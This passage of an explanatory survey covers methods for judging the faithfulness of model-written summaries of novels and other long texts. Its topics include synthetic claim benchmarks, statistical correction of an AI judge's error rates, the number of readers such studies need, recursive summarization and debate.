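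1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outlines each chapter, with five to seven main events and a list of characters. The outlines for a book come to about 8,700 tokens.
2. GPT-4o summarizes the whole book in about 600 tokens.
3. Claude picks two or three events from the outlines and writes a true claim, a false version of it and an explanation that cites chapters. Half of the claims combine events from at least two chapters, and the rest stay within one.
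4. Claude removes duplicates, and GPT-4o removes claims that the outlines don't support.

In one pair, masked rustlers steal a herd of cattle, which later turns up in General Pasquale's possession. In the false claim, a man called Harrison has the herd instead.

The outlines reduced wrong chapter citations and duplicates much more than they reduced invalid claims. When Claude worked from the full text, 28.9% of the claims in a small sample had explanations that cited the wrong chapters, and 17.3% were duplicates. With outlines, these shares fell to 4.6% and 3.0%. The share of invalid claims, such as "false" claims that were actually true, fell only from 11.5% to 9.1%.

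Filtering claims with a model can also change how hard a test is. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined pairs of sentences that test grammar. Models flagged few of the pairs that people had rejected, and the pairs they did flag were hard for other models. Removing those pairs would make a test easier without making it more accurate. The effect probably matters little for CLIPPER, where GPT-4o removed only 2.4% of the claims as invalid.

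Pham and colleagues used most of the claims to train three small models, then tested them on new books from the same collection and on NoCha. All the scores are pair accuracies:

| Model | CLIPPER test, before | CLIPPER test, after | NoCha, before | NoCha, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 76.0% | 16.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 32.4% |
| ProLong-512K-8B | 34.5% | 75.0% | 16.9% | 32.3% |

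On the CLIPPER test, the trained models got about three quarters of the pairs right. On NoCha, all three scored about 32%, not far above the 25% expected by chance. All three had started below 25%, so part of their gain may come from no longer giving both claims in a pair the same label.

### What readers put into a claim

Pham and colleagues think the gap comes from the events in the claims. An outline keeps the main events of a chapter, while a reader may remember a much smaller detail. One false claim in NoCha, about Benjamin Stevenson's *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*, is that none of the writers on the train went on an excursion to a gorge, because they had to stay for a festival event. Claude 3 Opus accepted the claim after finding a passage where the festival guests stay behind. But Juliet, who is also a successful writer, did go. An outline of that chapter might mention the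 excursion, but probably not that one of the tourists writes books.

There is also evidence that the small models improved partly by learning what model-written claims look like. Pham and colleagues trained another version of ProLong on claims about very short stories, averaging 742 tokens. This version wasn't trained to check claims against novels, but it still scored 63.0% on the CLIPPER test. On NoCha it scored 24.1%, about the same as guessing. Much of the improvement on the CLIPPER test therefore doesn't depend on training with long books. It could come from learning the format of the task, or from patterns in how Claude turns true claims into false ones.

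CLIPPER also leaves out books of more than 128,000 tokens, while many NoCha novels are longer. CLIPPER's novels are old enough that they may have been in the models' training data, though Pham and colleagues found no sign that this helped the small models before fine-tuning.

The results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from the people who wrote the claims. Researchers could find out by having readers write pairs about the novels in the CLIPPER test and running the same trained models on both sets. Pham and colleagues' collection includes *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, which many people have read. Since the books would be the same, neither their length nor the models' memory of them could explain a difference in the scores.

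## What the studies imply for checking long inputs at scale

A company that summarizes thousands of books can't hire a reader for each one. Kim and colleagues' own method costs $40 per summary, and they call it "simply not scalable". The automatic checkers they tested were too unreliable to replace readers in judging individual claims. But an unreliable checker can still help estimate the overall share of unfaithful claims if someone has measured how often it is wrong. A few hundred verdicts from readers are enough to measure that roughly.

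### Correcting a checker's count

Suppose Claude 3 Opus checks a large batch of new summaries and rejects 8% of the claims. Some of these are false alarms, and some unfaithful claims have slipped through. The share it rejects therefore has two parts:

share rejected = recall × error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

Here the error rate is the share of claims that are unfaithful, and the false-alarm rate is the share of faithful claims that the checker rejects. Solving for the error rate gives:

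error rate = (share rejected − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that judge other models' output.

On the seven FABLES novels, Claude rejected 59.4% of the unfaithful claims and 4.7% of the faithful ones (31 of 654). If it rejects 8% of the new claims, the estimated share that are unfaithful is (0.08 − 0.047) ÷ (0.594 − 0.047), or about 6%.

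This estimate depends on how accurate the two rates are. Claude's recall was measured on only 69 errors, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 70%, which would move the estimate from about 7.5% down to 5%. The false-alarm rate matters even more, because most claims are faithful and a small increase in the rate produces many more false alarms. Its plausible range is 3.4% to 6.7%, which would move the estimate from 8.2% down to 2.5%.

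*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that combines these uncertainties. For this example, it gives a range of about 3% to 9% for the error rate, even if the checker has judged so many new claims that the 8% is exact. About 85% of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues recommend collecting more of whichever human labels would reduce the uncertainty most, which here would be labels for faithful claims.

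The true range is probably wider still, because the formula treats the 723 claims as independent. They come from only seven books, with about 103 claims each, and a confusing novel or a strict reader can affect many of them. Kim and colleagues do not report how strongly the checker's mistakes cluster by book, but even a correlation of 0.02 between claims about the same book would widen the range to roughly 1% to 11%.

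### Why a new summarizer needs new measurements

The 8% in this example is also the share of Mixtral's claims that Claude rejected in the FABLES test. The correction gives an error rate of 6%, but the readers found 11.1%. The table applies the same correction to all five summarizers. Its last two columns are calculated from the F1 scores and counts that Kim and colleagues published.

| Summaries by | Rejected by Claude | Error rate after correction | Error rate according to readers | Errors Claude caught | False-alarm rate |
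|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 5.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0 of 1 | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | 11.7% | 12.6% | 6.7% | 9 of 11 | 6.6% |
| Mixtral | 8.0% | 6.0% | 11.1% | 10 of 18 | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10.5% | 10.5% | 13.7% | 9 of 17 | 3.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.0% | 18.8% | 16.5% | 13 of 22 | 6.3% |

Readers judged GPT-4 more faithful than Mixtral. Claude's raw verdicts reversed the two, and correcting them with shared rates widened the gap in the wrong direction, from 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points. Claude had caught a larger share of GPT-4's errors than of Mixtral's, but had also raised three times as many false alarms about GPT-4's faithful claims. Some of this could be chance because there were so few errors, but anyone who relied on the shared rates would still have ranked the two models wrongly.

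Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

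The correction divides by recall minus the false-alarm rate, which is called Youden's index. The index is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses, so the worse the checker, the more the division magnifies any error in the rates. In Fiedler's example, the index was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting the index for each model, and the difference between models with a confidence interval. Models should not share rates if the interval excludes zero, though sharing may still be unsafe when it includes zero. For GPT-4 and Mixtral in FABLES, the difference is 0.22 and the interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.54, so this test would not have ruled out sharing rates.

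Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about reusing rates. They show that the correction remains valid when the new material contains more or fewer errors than the old, as long as recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. That condition is doubtful for better summarizers, because studies of short stories have found that their remaining errors are often subtler. If Claude's recall fell to 40% and it rejected 8% of claims, the estimated error rate would be about 9% instead of 6%.

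A checker can also be better at some kinds of claims than others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that this can make estimates biased or unstable, and proposes a version of its method that allows for such differences. For novels, that could mean using separate rates for events and for high-level descriptions. But each group would need its own sample of known errors, and 69 errors are already too few for one group.

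Correcting a checker's results for its error rates saves money mainly when those rates can be reused, rather than measured again for each summarizer. If readers judged 723 claims from a new model and found 6% unfaithful, the estimate from their verdicts alone would have a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. Using the same verdicts to correct a checker would give a margin of about 3 points.

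Fiedler had better results with PPI++, a method that combines both kinds of verdict. It takes the error rate that people found in a sample and adjusts it if the checker rejects a larger or smaller share of claims in the full collection than in the sample. This helps more when the checker agrees more closely with people. Claude's verdicts in FABLES had a correlation of 0.54 with the readers', which would make 100 reader verdicts about as informative as 140. With a correlation of 0.9, they would be about as informative as 530.

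### Better summarizers need more readers

The fewer errors a summarizer makes, the more claims readers have to judge to measure its error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level, they need to judge about 1,140 independent claims per model. At 24 claims per summary, that means 48 books, almost twice as many as in FABLES.

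The table shows how quickly the numbers grow. The pay figures assume that readers judge two summaries per book, one from each of two models, at $40 per summary.

| Error rates to tell apart | Claims per model | Books | Readers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 199 | 9 | $720 |
| 5% and 10% | 434 | 19 | $1,520 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,141 | 48 | $3,840 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,318 | 97 | $7,760 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,673 | 195 | $15,600 |

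Claims from the same summary are not fully independent, so these estimates are low. With the earlier correlation of 0.02, the estimate rises from 48 books to about 70. Having both models summarize the same books would offset some of that increase.

A checker could compare the two models without readers, but it would need far more books. With Claude's rates from FABLES, it would reject 5.8% of the claims from the better model and 6.9% from the worse one. Detecting that difference takes about 7,800 claims per model, or about 330 books. The comparison also works only if those rates are the same for both models. If the false-alarm rate were just over one percentage point higher for the better model, the difference would disappear.

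Repeating a study for newer models is also difficult. *EuroExec* (2026), an evaluation of models on executive decisions, notes that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that researchers gradually lose access to the original experts. Contamination makes repeating a study even harder for novels, because each new study needs new books, and any older model in the comparison would have to summarize them too.

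### Who else has already read the text?

FABLES was affordable because people read novels for pleasure, so it could use judges who had already read the books. Outside fiction, the people most likely to know a long text are those who wrote it or work with it.

Subbiah and colleagues had nine writers judge summaries of their own unpublished short stories, and researchers could ask people who have written theses or long reports to do the same. Editors may be even better judges. They read a manuscript closely before publication, when no model can have trained on it, and they rely less than the writer does on what the text was meant to say. However, the publisher would have to agree to share the manuscript.

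The maintainers of a codebase know how its parts work together, so they could reject a false claim that one component uses another. But on a large project, this knowledge is spread over several people, and a correct verdict may be out of date after the next change. A programmer can settle some claims by running the code, which isn't possible with a novel.

Lawyers working on a case may know its documents very well, but they are committed to one side, have duties of confidentiality, and charge far more than the $18 an hour that FABLES readers earned. They are also harder to replace, because very few lawyers work on any one case, while a popular novel has thousands of readers. Editors, maintainers and lawyers are plausible judges because, like the novel readers, they already know the texts, but no published study seems to have used them to judge summaries of long texts they knew.

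For some long inputs, such as a company's complete email archive or a year of server logs, nobody has read the whole text. In a large lawsuit, a team may divide up the documents so that no one sees them all. At the reading speed that Karpinska and colleagues assume for novels, one person would need roughly 60 to 80 hours to read a million tokens. Someone has to check summaries of such material without knowing the whole text.

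### Judging one step at a time

In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid having people read whole books by having them judge small steps instead. They trained versions of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A program cut each book into about 200 pieces of around 600 tokens. The model summarized each piece, then merged the summaries hierarchically, combining 10 to 13 of the first summaries at a time.

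OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes the work as a test of how people could keep evaluating models as tasks become harder to judge. People trained the model by writing summaries for individual steps or choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step. At the higher levels, that text was a set of earlier summaries, so the judge might see none of the book itself. Reading and summarizing a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of these steps.

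To test the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Each reader wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and the other reader's on a scale from 1 to 7. The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model summaries were better.

The best model received a 6 for over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for over 15%. OpenAI describes a 6 as similar to the average rating for human-written summaries. On average, the models' summaries were still much worse than people's.

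The whole-book ratings were also clearly lower than those for any individual step. Wu and colleagues expected this because mistakes accumulate from one level to the next. People can therefore be fairly satisfied with every step while someone who has read the book is dissatisfied with the result.

One summary of Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, which the raters gave a 3, shows how this can happen. Gifty's brother, called Buzz, dies of a heroin overdose when the family has been in the United States for only three months. In the next paragraph, Nana becomes a basketball player, gets injured and dies of a heroin overdose. The best human-written summary has only one overdose death, that of Gifty's brother Nana. If the mistake entered at a lower level, someone who compared the final summary with the summaries below it could find support for both deaths.

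Other errors start with the first piece. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for "their hand", and the model took this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter, which neither the model nor a judge of that step would have seen, makes clear that the request is for a dance.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that two kinds of error are especially hard to catch this way. A detail in a mystery may seem unimportant until a later chapter reveals its meaning, and by then the summary of the earlier chapter has left it out. Love or resentment may also build up through many small moments, each too minor for a chapter summary. A judge could therefore approve every step without learning that the final summary omits the book's main theme.

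Wu and colleagues suggest letting judges consult the original text when the summaries are confusing or contradictory. They did not do this because the models' context windows were too small and it would have complicated the work. A judge can also trace a suspicious statement down through the levels of summaries to the passage it came from. This helps with false statements but not with omissions, which leave nothing to trace. Wu and colleagues also suggest that a model could learn how to divide up the task, though they doubt this would solve every problem. They leave open which tasks can be divided safely.

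### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person or another model decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this idea in 2018, and Wu and colleagues cite it as another way to break a hard task into parts that people can supervise.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using stories from QuALITY. The debaters had the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. A program marked which quotations appeared in the text. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

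Debate between two models could work well for some claims that are hard to check from a single passage. Suppose the models debate whether Patricia confronts June in *Yellowface*. The model defending the claim has to quote the confrontation. If it can't, a judge who hasn't read the novel still has good reason to reject the claim.

Claims about a book as a whole are harder to check. A model arguing that *Modern Divination* switches between viewpoints could quote one of the few passages that isn't from Aurelia's point of view. Its opponent could reply with passages that are, but the judge couldn't tell which were typical. Supporters of debate argue that the opponent has a strong incentive to point out missing context, but that works only if the opponent notices the problem and the judge can evaluate the reply.

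A debate also needs a question. If a summary of *Divine Rivals* left out Carver and the judge did not know to ask, nobody would debate whether he and Roman are the same person. The QuALITY texts are about a twenty-fourth as long as the average FABLES novel, so the results don't show how well debate works for whole books.

### Checking an answer against one chunk

Deng and colleagues avoid having people read the books. They give a model a whole novel, ask it questions, and check each answer against a single chunk of the text. In their framework, HAMLET, GPT-4o first lists the facts in each chunk at three levels, from the main theme to small details, and writes questions based on them. The 16 novels yielded 22,333 facts and 814 questions. GPT-4o then checks how many of the facts an answer contains and whether the chunk supports each sentence in it.

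The reported agreement of over 90% with experts combines two tests of 600 cases each. GPT-4o matched the experts 98.1% of the time on whether an answer contained a fact, and 91.6% of the time on whether a sentence was faithful. The faithfulness results show how much the short chunk helped:

| Who judged faithfulness | Text available | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One chunk | 91.6% |
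| Crowd workers, majority of three | One chunk | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | One chunk | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o, with an earlier method | Whole novel | 52.9% |

Using the chunk also reduced the cost of the evaluation from $10.50 to $0.53. But the experts were three graduate students whom Deng and colleagues chose for their English and their knowledge of language processing, not for having read the novels. Their agreement with GPT-4o is therefore good evidence that the model can check a sentence against a few pages, but weaker evidence that its judgments are accurate for the whole book.

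This matters because in 95% of the errors HAMLET found, the answer contained something that was not in the text and that a person could not reasonably infer from it. Since GPT-4o had only the chunk, it could have counted a true statement from another chapter as an error. Deng and colleagues interpret these cases as plausible inventions, and many probably are. The models' faithfulness scores were very low, between 0.45 and 0.63 for questions about the story, perhaps partly because the models used knowledge from elsewhere in the novel.

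HAMLET can also miss errors that involve more than one chunk. It does not check whether the events in a whole summary are in the right order, or whether a late revelation changes the meaning of an early scene. A false statement could pass if the chunk supports it but a later chapter shows that it was a lie.

Deng and colleagues would reply that the alternatives are worse for checking details. The checker with the whole novel did little better than guessing, and they distrust readers' memory of small details. Each question is also about one chunk, so an answer that brings in other chapters may be off topic. This is a reasonable defence of HAMLET as a test of whether a model can find and report details in a long text, but it is less convincing for judging a summary of the whole book, which has to combine chapters.

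Another method tests whether questions about a book can be answered from its summary. In *BookAsSumQA*, Miyazato, Wei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o Mini extract the relationships between characters, events and ideas from 30 old books and turn the most important ones into questions. A model then answered the questions using only a summary, and the researchers compared its answers with the expected ones. This method could reveal that a summary of *Divine Rivals* leaves out who Carver is, if one of the questions covers it. It would not catch a false claim unrelated to any of the questions.

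Miyazato and colleagues compared seven summarization methods, and six of them scored between 20.6 and 22.5 out of 100 on the main measure of word overlap. They acknowledge that they have not yet compared these scores with human judgments, so it is unclear whether readers would notice such small differences. They also warn that the models may have used outside knowledge, which is likely with books this old. The books' age should also make it easier to find people who have read them. A few dozen of these readers could judge the same summaries to test whether the scores predict what people think of them.
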